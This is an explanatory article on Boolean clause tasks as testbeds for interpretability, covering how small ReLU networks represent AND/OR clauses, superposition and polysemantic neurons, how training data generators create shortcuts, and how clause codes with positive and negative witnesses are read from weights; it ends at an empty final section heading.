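# Boolean clause tasks as testbeds for how neural networks represent logical features

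## Boolean clauses, neurons and interference

Boolean clause tasks are small, artificial classification problems that researchers use to study how neural networks represent and compute logical features. Researchers write a formula over variables that can each be True or False, train a small network to output the formula's truth value, and then look for the pieces of the formula in the trained weights. Because they wrote the formula, they know which properties of the input the network has to detect and how many there are, whereas no such list exists for a network trained on text or photographs.

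This work belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. Networks are hard to interpret partly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity alone is not enough to tell which of them is present. Boolean tasks reproduce this problem in networks small enough for a person to check every weight.

### Formulas and assignments

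A *literal* is a variable or its negation: x₁, or ¬x₁ ("not x₁"). A *clause* joins a few literals with AND (∧) or with OR (∨). A formula in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF) is an OR of AND-clauses, and it is True as soon as one clause has all its literals True. *Conjunctive normal form* (CNF) is the reverse, an AND of OR-clauses, and such a formula is True only when every clause has at least one True literal. With four variables and two clauses, the two forms look like this:

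- DNF: (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄)
- CNF: (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₃ ∨ x₄)

An *assignment* gives every variable a value, 1 for True and 0 for False. Four variables allow 16 assignments, of which these are five:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | DNF formula | CNF formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False | False |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False | False |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | True | False |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | False | True |
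| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | True | True |

The third and fourth rows each have two True variables, and the formulas disagree on both rows, so counting the True variables isn't enough to evaluate the formulas. A network that evaluates the DNF formula has to detect whether x₁ and x₂ are both True or x₃ and x₄ are both True.

Much of the work uses especially simple DNF formulas. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) train networks on *monotone read-once* formulas, which contain no negations and use each variable exactly once. Each clause has four literals, so a formula with eight clauses has 32 variables. The example above is also monotone and read-once, but has shorter clauses.

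### Evaluating a formula and deciding whether it is satisfiable

Two different tasks share this vocabulary. In *formula evaluation*, the formula is fixed, the input is an assignment, and the answer is the formula's truth value on that assignment. In the *Boolean satisfiability problem* (SAT), the input is the formula itself, and the task is to decide whether any assignment makes it True.

Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, which means that every problem in the class NP can be rewritten as a SAT problem. No known method is fast on all instances. Bünz and Lamm (2017), in *Graph Neural Networks and Boolean Satisfiability*, used a neural network to classify random CNF formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. They turned each formula into a graph with one node for each variable and one for its negation, and linked nodes that appear together in a clause. Half the formulas were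 satisfiable, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The network reached about 70 per cent on the formulas nearest the region where SAT is hardest and about 65 per cent on two other sets. Bünz and Lamm describe satisfiability as a question about a formula's "capacity to mean", as opposed to what it means under a particular assignment.

Evaluation needs no search, because a single pass through the formula is enough to check each clause against the assignment. Papers on evaluation nevertheless use the terms of satisfiability. Kong and colleagues call their formulas "satisfiable", and the label on each training example indicates whether the assignment satisfies the formula. A monotone formula would be trivial as a SAT instance, since setting every variable to True always satisfies it.

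The network sees only labeled assignments, never the formula, and has to work out from them which variables belong together. How hard this is in general depends on the kind of formula. Tavares, Avelar and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks*, cite Leslie Valiant's 1984 proof that CNF formulas with a bounded number of literals per clause are learnable in polynomial time, while learning unrestricted DNF formulas remains difficult. DNF formulas with similarly bounded clauses are also learnable in polynomial time, by Valiant's argument with True and False swapped.

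Tavares and colleagues also show that evaluating a formula can be much easier than solving it. They trained a separate network to evaluate each of a set of CNF formulas encoding two NP-complete problems, graph colouring and finding cliques (sets of points in a graph that are all linked to one another). Networks with two hidden layers of 200 and 100 neurons averaged at least 99.79 per cent accuracy on every family of formulas, and the lowest accuracy on a single formula was 98.24 per cent. These scores probably overstate the networks' ability a little, because the False examples were random assignments. A random assignment to a formula with hundreds of clauses usually breaks many of them at once, so a network could do well without tracking each clause.

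Tavares and colleagues' second experiment is harder to explain away. They measured what share of 110,000 random formulas with three literals per clause a single-hidden-layer network learned perfectly. That share never peaked at the ratio of clauses to variables where formulas are hardest to solve. The networks learned none of the smallest formulas perfectly, although these have ten variables and therefore only 1,024 possible assignments. The researchers suspect that small formulas have too few satisfying assignments to learn from.

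Their project did involve the hard search, but at an earlier stage. To get True examples of a large CNF formula, they had to find satisfying assignments, which required a SAT solver and a specialised sampler. A monotone DNF formula needs no such search, because setting all the variables in any one clause to 1 makes the formula True.

### One neuron as a soft AND

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The usual choice in these studies is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, start from the fact that one such neuron can compute an AND:

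ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − b)

Here both weights are 1 and the bias is −b. With b = 1 and inputs of 0 or 1, the arithmetic is exact:

- neither variable True: ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) = 0
- one variable True: ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0
- both variables True: ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1

A longer clause needs a larger threshold. For four variables, b = 3 keeps the neuron at zero unless all four are True. A negated literal takes a negative weight. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ because it is positive only when x₁ is True and x₂ is False.

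Gradient descent adjusts the weights step by step to reduce error, and nothing makes it land on such round numbers. Adler and colleagues therefore speak of *soft* Boolean logic, in which the inputs and the threshold b are real numbers and only the general shape of the response matters. With b = 0.6 and the weights still at 1, the neuron outputs 0.4 when one variable is True and 1.4 when both are. The first output should be 0, but a later neuron can still distinguish the two cases.

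OR differs only in the bias. ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with b = 0, gives 0 when both variables are False, 1 when one is True and 2 when both are. The 2 is not a truth value, but this doesn't matter if later steps depend only on whether the number is zero or positive. Adler and colleagues checked this difference in bias in trained networks with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons, looking at the neurons whose output counts as evidence for True. The average bias of these neurons was −0.61 when the formula was an OR of two-variable ANDs, somewhat closer to zero than the exact construction would suggest, and 0.0079 when it was a plain OR of all the variables.

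A whole DNF formula fits in a network with one hidden layer. Hidden neurons compute the AND-clauses, and a single output neuron computes their OR by adding up their values and comparing the total with a threshold. For CNF, one option is to reverse this arrangement, with ORs in the hidden layer and an AND at the output. Another is for the hidden neurons to detect failed clauses. The clause x₁ ∨ x₂ fails only when both variables are False, which is also the only case where ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) is positive. If this neuron has a negative output weight, a failed clause pushes the answer towards False. The two arrangements compute the same function by De Morgan's laws, the rules for moving a negation through AND and OR. Adler and colleagues expected their trained networks to use the first arrangement but found the second.

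### When clauses share a neuron

So far each clause has had a neuron to itself. Suppose instead that one neuron serves both clauses of the example, with weight 1 on all four variables and a bias of −1:

| x₁ x₂ x₃ x₄ | Formula | Neuron for x₁ ∧ x₂ | Neuron for x₃ ∧ x₄ | Shared neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 0 | False | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 0 | True | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 1 | True | 0 | 1 | 1 |
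| 1 0 1 0 | False | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, one variable from each clause is True and neither clause holds, but the shared neuron gives the same output as it does for a satisfied clause.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, usually one clause in these tasks. A neuron that helps represent several features, such as the shared neuron here, is *polysemantic*. *Interference* is the error that one feature causes in the reading of another because they share neurons or weights. In this example, x₃ completes a pair with x₁ that only x₂ should complete. *Superposition* means representing or computing more features than the layer has neurons.

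Despite the results in that table, superposition works if each clause uses several neurons and no two clauses use the same set. For example, four neurons form six pairs, and each pair can be assigned to one of six two-variable clauses, with twelve variables in all. Every neuron has weight 1 on the variables of its three clauses and a bias of −1. When both variables of a clause are True and the rest are False, its two neurons output 1 each, for a total of 2. When two True variables come from different clauses, those clauses share at most one neuron, so the total is at most 1. An output threshold of 1.5 therefore correctly classifies all 66 assignments with exactly two True variables, using four neurons for six features.

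The scheme depends on few variables being True at once. If three clauses use neurons 1 and 2, neurons 1 and 3, and neurons 2 and 3, and one variable of each clause is True, then no clause holds, but all three neurons output 1 and their total of 3 easily passes the threshold. Researchers call inputs with few active features *sparse*, and sparsity keeps such collisions rare.

Neurons can be polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to give each clause its own. Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden neurons on a formula of eight two-variable clauses, so it had enough neurons to dedicate two to each clause. One neuron still served four clauses, and it responded about as strongly to x₃ and x₄, which belong to different clauses, as to x₃ and x₁₁, which form a clause. The researchers hypothesize that there are far more ways to encode the formula in the weights with overlaps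 than without, so gradient descent is more likely to find an overlapping encoding.

A recent survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, makes the distinction precise. Each feature has a direction, the list of amounts it contributes to every neuron. Their definition of superposition asks for two things: the directions must overlap, in the sense that their inner products are not all zero, and a single decoding rule must recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Two features that sit on separate neurons fail the first test. They go on failing it if one rotates the whole representation by 45 degrees, even though each neuron then responds to both features, because the directions are still at right angles and rotating back restores everything. (The definition can also hold for a set of features smaller than the layer, so Shi and colleagues count features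 per dimension separately.)

One cannot rotate a hidden layer with ReLUs as freely, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero in each neuron separately. It therefore matters which neuron represents which features, and changing coordinates cannot remove the effects of sharing a neuron, as in the table.

Shi and colleagues also work through the smallest possible case, two features stored in a single number. Let each feature independently be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and store the difference h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are active, because h is then zero and both appear absent. This happens with probability p², so if p is 0.05, the scheme fails on average once in 400 inputs, and its total expected squared error is 2p² = 0.005. Storing only the first feature and always guessing 0 for the second would give an expected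 squared error of p = 0.05, ten times as much. The decoder has to be nonlinear, because the best linear one leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained however small p becomes.

### From storing features to computing them

The current interest in superposition goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard. Their main model compresses a list of sparse feature values x into fewer dimensions with a weight matrix W, and is trained to reconstruct x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). When features are frequently active, the trained model represents only as many as it has dimensions. As features become sparser, it also represents extra ones in overlapping directions. This directly demonstrated that training can produce superposition. The researchers could show this because they had defined the features themselves, whereas in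 an ordinary network, as they point out, there is no ground truth about what the features are.

But the task is to store features. The correct output is the input, so a nonlinear hidden layer has nothing useful to compute. When Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU with a bias on the hidden layer, the model learned a positive bias, which pushed the neurons into the range where a ReLU is linear. They then added a task that does need the hidden ReLU, computing the absolute value of each feature, and found superposition there too, with 100 features on 40 neurons. Even in that task, each output depends on only one input feature.

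A clause such as x₁ ∧ x₂ is a different sort of target because its truth depends on both inputs, and the network has to combine them while other clauses use the same neurons. Shi and colleagues stress that a code can preserve Boolean inputs without computing their ANDs. Adler and Shavit had already designed networks by hand that provably compute many ANDs with shared neurons, and the starting question of the 2025 study was whether training ever produces something similar.

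Boolean formulas also suit experiments for practical reasons. With 32 variables there are about 4.3 billion assignments, and labelling each one takes a single pass through the formula, so data never run out, though drawing a useful sample is a separate problem. Experimenters can also make the task more demanding by adding clauses or removing neurons. Adler and colleagues kept the input at 32 variables and trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons on formulas of between 2 and 64 clauses. Kong and colleagues also vary both, treating the number of clauses as a control on demand and the width of the layer as a control on capacity. Clause length can vary too, with some experiments using pairs of variables and others groups of four.

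The true features are "known" only in the sense that the researcher knows the formula. A network only has to match the formula's truth table, which many other formulas share. For example, the CNF networks were trained on ORs of variables but ended up detecting ANDs of negated variables. The list of clauses tells the researcher what to look for first, but finding out whether the network uses those clauses as its own features requires examining the weights.

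## Choosing the formula and the inputs

Before training, the researcher chooses a formula and a way to generate the assignments used as examples. Both choices affect what the network learns. If a network can predict the labels of these examples without detecting any clause, training may well produce one that does so. A search for clauses in its weights would then fail for reasons unrelated to superposition.

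### What each part of the formula controls

Clause length affects how hard it is to tell a satisfied clause from one that almost holds. A *near-miss input* is an assignment that satisfies all but one literal of a clause and leaves the formula False. When every variable belongs to a two-variable clause, any False assignment with at least one True variable is a near-miss, so there is no need to construct them. Near-misses are rarer with four-variable clauses. If eight such clauses cover 32 variables and five variables are True at random, only about 6 per cent of assignments are near-misses, with exactly three True variables in the same clause, and about one in 900 satisfies a clause. An experimenter who wants many examples of either kind has to construct them.

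The number of features is set by the number of clauses. In the read-once formulas of Kong and colleagues, every new clause brings four new variables, so the input grows with the number of features, from 12 variables (three clauses) to 128 (32 clauses) in one series of measurements. Adler and colleagues instead draw the clauses at random from a fixed set of 32 variables, so clauses share more variables as their number grows. With two clauses, at least 24 of the 32 variables are unused, while with 64 clauses each variable appears in eight clauses on average. If error rises as clauses are added to a fixed set of variables, the cause may be the number of features, the sharing of variables, or both.

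Kong and colleagues chose a monotone read-once DNF because it uses each variable only once and has no negation. Each clause is then a separate feature, and any interference between clauses has to arise inside the network. However, such a formula cannot be used to study how a network handles a variable that appears in two clauses.

Adler and colleagues also trained networks on clauses with one negated literal, such as x₈ ∧ x₁₇ ∧ x₂₀ ∧ ¬x₂₈. Switching a variable from False to True can make such a clause False, which never happens with a monotone formula. This clause is True when only x₁, x₈, x₁₇ and x₂₀ are True, but False when x₂₈ is True instead of x₁, even though four variables are True in both cases. Negation is also an obvious reason for some input weights to be negative. In a monotone formula, negative weights need another explanation, such as cancelling interference.

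The choice between DNF and CNF changes which inputs are informative. *Influential coalitions for Boolean Functions* (2014) traces the read-once DNF to Ben-Or and Linial, who called its groups of variables "tribes", and defines a dual function that keeps the groups but swaps AND and OR. Satisfied AND-clauses are rare in a DNF formula when few variables are True, whereas a CNF formula needs mostly True inputs to keep failed OR-clauses rare. For eight two-variable OR-clauses, Adler and colleagues made each variable True with probability 0.75, aiming for a roughly even split of labels. Each clause then fails with probability 1/16, and the formula is True on about 60 per cent of inputs. For a plain OR of 16 variables they used a probability of 0.043, which makes the formula True on almost exactly half of inputs.

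With a single output, the label shows only whether at least one clause holds. Adler and colleagues also tried two outputs, each with its own formula of eight four-variable clauses over the same 32 variables. Each variable appears once in each formula, which reintroduces variable reuse in a controlled way. They generated 50,000 inputs with eight to ten True variables and made the four combinations of labels equally likely. With 32 hidden neurons, the network got both outputs right on 97.30 per cent of test inputs after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They treat the extra output as a small step towards a second hidden layer, which would also need several features from the first.

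### The trouble with uniform random inputs

The obvious way to generate inputs is to flip a fair coin for every variable. A clause of w variables then holds with probability 2⁻ʷ. If s clauses share no variables, they are independent, and the formula is False only when all of them fail:

P(True) = 1 − (1 − 2⁻ʷ)ˢ

*Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* (2022) lists the matching formula for False as a basic fact about tribes functions. It gives these shares of True assignments:

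| Number of clauses | Two variables per clause | Four variables per clause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 12% |
| 4 | 68% | 23% |
| 8 | 90% | 40% |
| 16 | 99% | 64% |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 87% |

Raising the number of four-variable clauses from 2 to 32 also raises the share of True labels from 12 to 87 per cent, so an experimenter can't tell which change affected the network. True and False labels are close to evenly split only at particular sizes, such as 11 clauses of four variables.

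The labels also carry little information about individual clauses. With eight two-variable clauses, only 30 per cent of the True assignments satisfy exactly one clause, so a True label usually cannot be attributed to a single pair. With eight four-variable clauses, that share rises to 79 per cent, but most variables then have no effect on the label for most inputs. *Average-case deterministic query complexity of boolean functions with fixed weight* (2024) gives the probability that flipping one variable changes the label as 2γ/(2ʷ − 1), where γ is the share of False assignments and w is the number of variables per clause. For eight four-variable clauses, this is about 8 per cent.

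Uniform inputs are useful for measuring how much of the whole truth table a model has learned. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) use them for this purpose in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*. Their algorithm receives a random sample of rows from a truth table, and they define its error as the share of all possible assignments that it gets wrong. But someone studying how clauses share neurons usually needs balanced labels, few active clauses at a time, and many examples close to the boundary between True and False.

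### Counting True variables instead of detecting clauses

Uniform inputs also allow a shortcut. In a monotone formula, an assignment with more True variables is more likely to satisfy some clause. With eight four-variable clauses, assignments that make the formula True have 17.6 True variables on average, and those that make it False have 14.9. A rule that answers True whenever at least 18 of the 32 variables are True is right about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for always answering False. A single neuron can compute this rule without any information about which variables share a clause.

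The number of True variables matters because a fitted linear model relies on it. A linear rule gives each variable a weight, adds up the weights of the True variables and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose that all clauses have the same length, no variable appears twice, and the data generator treats all clauses and variables alike. Then exchanging the weights of two variables doesn't change the expected loss. For squared error and the logistic loss, averaging two rules never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. Averaging a best rule over all such exchanges therefore gives a best rule with equal weights, which depends only on the number of True variables. If that number has the same distribution among True and False inputs, it carries no information about the label, and the best common weight is zero.

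This argument applies to the loss used in fitting, but not fully to accuracy. Suppose half the inputs are True and each of those satisfies one of eight clauses picked at random. The linear rule x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 4 is then right on every False input and at least one True input in eight, so it scores at least 56 per cent. Matching the counts prevents logistic regression from beating chance, except through noise in a finite sample, but a few linear rules still do slightly better than chance.

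Matched counts don't ensure that the network learns the whole AND, either. In a balanced data set, every input might have five True variables, with the False inputs otherwise random. A network that answers True whenever at least three True variables fall in the same clause would get every True input right and about 94 per cent of the False ones, for 97 per cent accuracy. It would have learned how the variables are grouped, but not that all four variables in a clause must be True. If every False input were a near-miss, the same network would answer True every time and score 50 per cent.

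Other shortcuts may remain. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) found that the language model BERT reached high accuracy on logical reasoning problems like those in its training data without learning the correct reasoning function. Simple statistics of a problem contained a good deal of information about its answer. Such statistics are inherent in the task and can be too numerous and complicated to remove from the data. A fixed read-once formula is a far simpler case because symmetry determines which linear statistic matters, but this holds only if the generator treats all variables alike.

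### Two published generators

For their main experiments on four-variable clauses, Adler and colleagues generate each example as follows:

1. Choose the label True or False with equal probability, and pick one of the formula's clauses at random.
2. For a True example, set all four variables of the clause to True, then add between zero and two further True variables.
3. For a False example, set only three of the four variables to True. Then add further True variables until there are between four and six in total, while keeping the formula False.

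The researchers use 20,000 examples for each formula and average the results over ten random formulas per setting. In most of these experiments, a fixed Hadamard matrix (a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles to one another) mixes the variables before the network receives them, and the researchers undo the mixing when they read the weights. They report similar results without the mixing.

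Examples with either label have four to six True variables, so the count should not help predict the label as long as each count is equally common under both. Because every False example is a near-miss, the network never trains on other kinds of False input, such as four True variables from four different clauses of a read-once formula, so its accuracy on the generated data does not show how it would handle them.

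Kong and colleagues mix two kinds of False example. For a formula with m variables in clauses of four, half the examples are True and half are False, and the procedure is:

1. For a True example, pick a clause and set its four variables to True. Choose a total between m/4 and m/4 + m/8, rounding both fractions down, and add True variables from outside the clause until the input reaches that total. With 32 variables, the total lies between 8 and 12.
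2. For half of the False examples, build an input in the same way and then switch off one variable of the chosen clause. Try again if another clause happens to hold.
3. For the other half, draw random assignments and reject any that satisfy the formula.
4. Replace each True with a random number between 3 and 3.5, and each False with one between 0 and 0.5.

The random False examples cover cases that the near-misses leave out, but the counts of True variables no longer match exactly. Step 2 switches one variable off without switching another on, so the near-misses have 7 to 11 True variables, while the True inputs have 8 to 12. A rule that only counts True variables can separate the two groups with about 60 per cent accuracy. Anyone reusing the generator could remove this difference by switching on one more variable in a different clause.

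If each variable in the random False examples were True with probability one half, about five in six of these examples would have more than 12 True variables. No True example has that many, so a network could identify most of the random False examples just by counting True variables. Drawing the number of True variables from the same range as in the True examples avoids this problem.

The numbers in step 4 are meant to make training more stable and to give the ReLU neurons large enough inputs. They preserve the logic because the four variables of a satisfied clause add up to between 12 and 14, and those of a near-miss to between 9 and 11, so a threshold between 11 and 12 separates the two. Because the scale is different, biases from these networks are not directly comparable with those from networks whose inputs are 0 and 1.

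In another generator from Adler and colleagues, a small exception means that the number of True variables can sometimes reveal the label. The task has 128 variables, and the label is True if four consecutive variables are True. Every input is supposed to have exactly six True variables within a stretch of eight. To make a False input, the program draws candidates until one has no run of four, and after 20 failures it uses a string with no True variables. About one candidate in five passes, so if the attempts are independent, roughly 1 per cent of the False inputs are empty strings. That is too few to matter much here, but a stricter rejection rule would produce more.

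### How the input distribution changes the network

The input distribution affects a network's weights as well as its accuracy. Adler and colleagues look for *codes*, the sets of neurons whose weight signs mark a clause, and count how often each pattern of signs appears. They warn that the input distribution "matters quite a bit" for these counts, though not for the general trends as formulas grow. Pattern counts from a network trained on one input distribution are therefore a poor benchmark for a network trained on another, even if both learned the same formula.

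The balance of True and False training examples affects the signs of the hidden neurons' output weights. Neurons with positive output weights, called *positive witnesses*, provide evidence that the formula is True, while those with negative output weights, called *negative witnesses*, provide evidence that it is False. On balanced data, about half the neurons end up in each group. When 90 per cent of the training examples are True, there are very few negative witnesses.

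The explanation starts with how a single example changes an output weight. With the usual loss for two-way classification, the gradient for that weight is (p − y)h, where p is the predicted probability of True, y is the label (1 or 0) and h is the output of the hidden neuron. After a ReLU, h is never negative. When h is positive, a gradient step raises the weight for a True example, because p − y is negative, and lowers it for a False one. When h is zero, the weight doesn't change. A training set with mostly True examples therefore tends to push output weights upwards. This account is incomplete because the size of each step also depends on how wrong the prediction is, and Adler and colleagues leave a precise account as an open problem. They mention the 90 per cent experiment only in passing and give no figures for it.

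Even so, the finding is a strong reason to balance the labels. A DNF formula with eight two-variable clauses is True on 90 per cent of uniform inputs. A researcher who trained on such data might find hardly any negative witnesses and conclude that networks don't need them, when the sampling had caused the scarcity.

### Which Boolean formulas networks learn easily

No generator makes every formula learnable. The standard hard case is parity, which is True when an odd number of the variables in some fixed set are True. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that gradient descent cannot learn the class of parity functions in a number of steps polynomial in the number of variables. Small ReLU networks can represent every parity function, so the difficulty is in finding the weights. This is a worst-case result, so most functions that such a network can represent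 may still be easy to learn.

*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) argues, under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm learns all DNF formulas if the number of clauses can grow with the number of variables, however slowly. DNF formulas with bounded clause length can be learned in polynomial time, so the hard formulas must include clauses that get longer as variables are added. The result therefore doesn't apply to formulas made of two-variable or four-variable clauses.

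*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) proves that a network can learn a circuit of two-input gates if, among other conditions, each gate's output correlates with the label under the input distribution. Training then moves each part of the network towards the matching gate, and the number of examples and the running time grow only polynomially. The theorem covers a specific training algorithm, so it does not directly apply to the networks in the clause experiments, but its main condition is useful for judging a data set. In a symmetric read-once task, matching the counts makes each individual variable uncorrelated with the label. The pair x₁ ∧ x₂ from one clause is still more common among True inputs than among near-misses, because switching off one of the clause's four variables makes the pair false half the time. Removing the shortcut therefore also removes the simplest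 signal that training could start from, but it leaves a usable signal in the pairs.

Untrained networks already favour some functions over others. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard and Skalse (2019) analysed a single neuron with random weights and no bias. They proved that, with n inputs, the number of assignments the neuron labels True is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. For four inputs, each number from 0 to 15 has probability 1/16. Only one function labels all 16 assignments False, so that function has probability 1/16, whereas several functions that label eight assignments True share the same probability. Individual functions with very uneven labels are therefore more likely on average, and adding ReLU layers strengthens this tendency. This bias favours formulas that are True on 99 per cent of assignments, which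 is one more reason not to read much into high accuracy on them.

Neural networks also have a related bias toward simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) varied the strength of this bias in tanh networks by changing the spread of the initial weights. Weakening the bias clearly worsened generalisation on simple targets, but the networks did poorly on very complex targets either way. In ReLU networks, the spread hardly changed the bias, so it is probably not an important setting in the clause experiments.

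Tavares and colleagues trained networks on 13 large CNF formulas from a benchmark, the largest with 486,193 variables and about 2.6 million clauses. The networks reached 100 per cent accuracy in cross-validation on all of them. This is not strong evidence that networks can learn such large formulas, because the researchers aimed for only 500 satisfying examples per formula, which cannot teach a network 2.6 million separate clauses. A decision tree with default settings, which tests one variable at a time, reached between 92.6 and 98.4 per cent on the same data, so most of the False examples were evidently easy to recognise from a few variables.

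Easy False examples may also help explain why the networks learned fewer of the small random formulas perfectly than of the large ones. A uniform random assignment breaks each three-literal clause with probability 1/8. In the region where formulas are hardest to solve, a formula with 10 variables has about 55 clauses, so a random assignment breaks about seven of them. A formula with 100 variables has 431 clauses, and a random assignment breaks about 54 of them, which should make the False examples much easier to recognise. In the same experiment, formulas with fewer clauses per variable were learned perfectly less often, and ReLU networks learned more formulas than sigmoid networks.

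Ghoukasian and Kratsios developed an algorithm that builds a logical circuit from small groups of influential variables, then converts it exactly into a ReLU network. They compared it with ordinary trained networks of the same depth and width on random functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. The algorithm did better in several settings where there was little data or the functions suited its way of choosing variables, and ordinary training did better in others.

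### Checks before training

Four checks on the data take minutes and rule out most of these problems.

Label balance should be measured first, separately for every formula size in the experiment, because the accuracy of always giving the more common answer is the baseline for every later result. For the CNF data of Adler and colleagues, that baseline is about 60 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent that balanced labels would give.

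The next step is to compute a count-only baseline, which predicts the more common training label for each number of True variables. This is better than a single threshold because a network can easily learn that both very low and very high counts mean False. The smallest formulas need particular care. For 12 variables, the rule of Kong and colleagues sets the total at three or four True variables, but a True input already has four from its satisfied clause. Taken literally, the rule gives every True input exactly four True variables and every near-miss exactly three, so counting separates them perfectly.

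A linear baseline, such as logistic regression, detects shortcuts that treat variables unequally. The random formulas of Adler and colleagues need one because many variables go unused, about 11 of the 32 on average when there are eight clauses. Suppose a formula has two clauses with no variable in common. A True input has at least four True variables among the eight that matter. A False input has three in one clause, plus any extra ones that fall in the other. If the extra variables are spread evenly and the three totals are equally common, a linear rule that counts only the eight relevant variables scores about 87 per cent, even though True and False inputs have matching overall counts. The results of Tavares and colleagues suggest that a small decision tree is a useful addition.

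The last check is whether any test assignments also appear in the training set. In the generator of Adler and colleagues, a clause has only 407 distinct True inputs: one with no extra variables, 28 with one and 378 with two. A formula with two clauses therefore has at most 814, so about 10,000 True training examples repeat them many times. A random split would put the same assignments in both the training and test sets, so one should remove duplicates before splitting. In the data of Kong and colleagues, the random numbers in step 4 make copies of one assignment look different, so the split has to come before that step. Their published training procedure also keeps the epoch with the highest test accuracy, which biases the reported accuracy slightly upward. A third set of assignments, used only for choosing the epoch, would prevent this.

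Held-out data from the same generator covers very little of the truth table, because assignments with four to six True variables make up less than 0.03 per cent of all assignments to 32 variables. A second test set from outside the generator's distribution, with more True variables or with True variables spread across many clauses, shows whether the network computes the formula on other inputs too or only on the kind it was trained on.

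## Reading clause codes from the weights

Once a network has learned to label assignments correctly, Adler and colleagues look for the known clauses in the signs of its weights, without running it on any input. Their clearest example is a network with 16 input variables, 16 hidden neurons and eight two-variable clauses.

The input weights of this network form a table with one row for each neuron and one column for each variable, 256 numbers in all. Three steps make the clauses visible:

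1. Split the rows by the sign of the neuron's output weight, with the positive witnesses (evidence for True) at the top and the negative witnesses (evidence for False) below.
2. Reorder the columns so that the two variables of each clause stand next to each other.
3. Among the positive witnesses, mark the rows in which both variables of a clause have a positive weight. These rows are the code for that clause.

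The code for the clause x₃ ∧ x₁₁ consists of six neurons. The variables x₃ and x₄, which belong to different clauses, share positive weights on only two neurons.

A simplified example shows why this difference is enough. Suppose every positive weight is 1, every bias is −1 and every positive witness has an output weight of 1. When only x₃ and x₁₁ are True, each of the code's six neurons outputs 1, for a total of 6. When only x₃ and x₄ are True, the total is 2. An output threshold of 4 separates the two cases. However, a neuron with positive weights from all three variables responds equally to both pairs, which is why the single neuron that serves four clauses looks so confusing on its own.

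The variables of a clause must share neurons for the AND to work. If x₃ and x₁₁ fed into different neurons, no neuron could respond to the combination. Adler and colleagues call their theory *feature channel coding*, where a channel is the code shared by one feature's inputs. *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, a paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference with nearly the same abstract, also uses the term.

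Elhage and colleagues described an earlier form of the idea when they noticed that features in their polysemantic models typically corresponded to sets of neurons. In a model with ten features and five neurons, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons once the features were sparse enough. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so every feature could have its own. Those codes only had to distinguish stored features, whereas a clause code also has to combine two inputs.

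### What the negative witnesses add

Positive witnesses alone can't always distinguish a satisfied clause from several half-satisfied ones. If three variables from three different clauses are True, and each pair shares two positive witnesses that the other pairs don't, then six neurons output 1 each under the simplified numbers. The total is 6, the same as for a satisfied clause.

The negative witnesses deal with this problem by giving the two variables of a clause weights of opposite sign, whereas positive witnesses give them weights of the same sign. For example, a negative witness might have a weight of 1 from x₃ and −1 from x₁₁. With no bias, it computes ReLU(x₃ − x₁₁), which is positive only when x₃ is True and x₁₁ is False. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the opposite case. Together they compute the exclusive or (XOR) of the two variables, which is True when exactly one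 of them is. Both neurons have negative output weights, so a half-satisfied clause pushes the answer towards False, but a satisfied clause does not because its two input weights cancel in each neuron.

If each clause in the simplified example has one such pair of negative witnesses, with output weights of −1, three half-satisfied clauses give a total of 6 − 3 = 3. A satisfied clause alone still gives 6, so the threshold of 4 again separates the two cases.

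Negative witnesses can even take over the thresholding. For any two non-negative inputs a and b,

ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a) = 2 min(a, b)

For inputs of 0 and 1, the right-hand side is 2 when both are True and 0 otherwise, so it computes an exact AND. The first neuron has no bias and would compute an OR on its own. Positive witnesses don't have to suppress half-satisfied clauses by themselves, which may be one reason why their average bias in networks of this size was −0.61 instead of the −1 of the textbook construction.

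In practice the negative witnesses also have to be shared between clauses, since a separate pair for each of the eight would use all 16 neurons. Sharing makes them less reliable. For example, a negative witness with weight 1 from x₃ and −1 from x₄ outputs zero when both are True, even though two clauses are half satisfied, so another negative witness with different signs has to respond instead. With randomly chosen signs, a negative witness outputs 0.5 on average whether one or two clauses are half satisfied.

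### Recovering a formula from the weights

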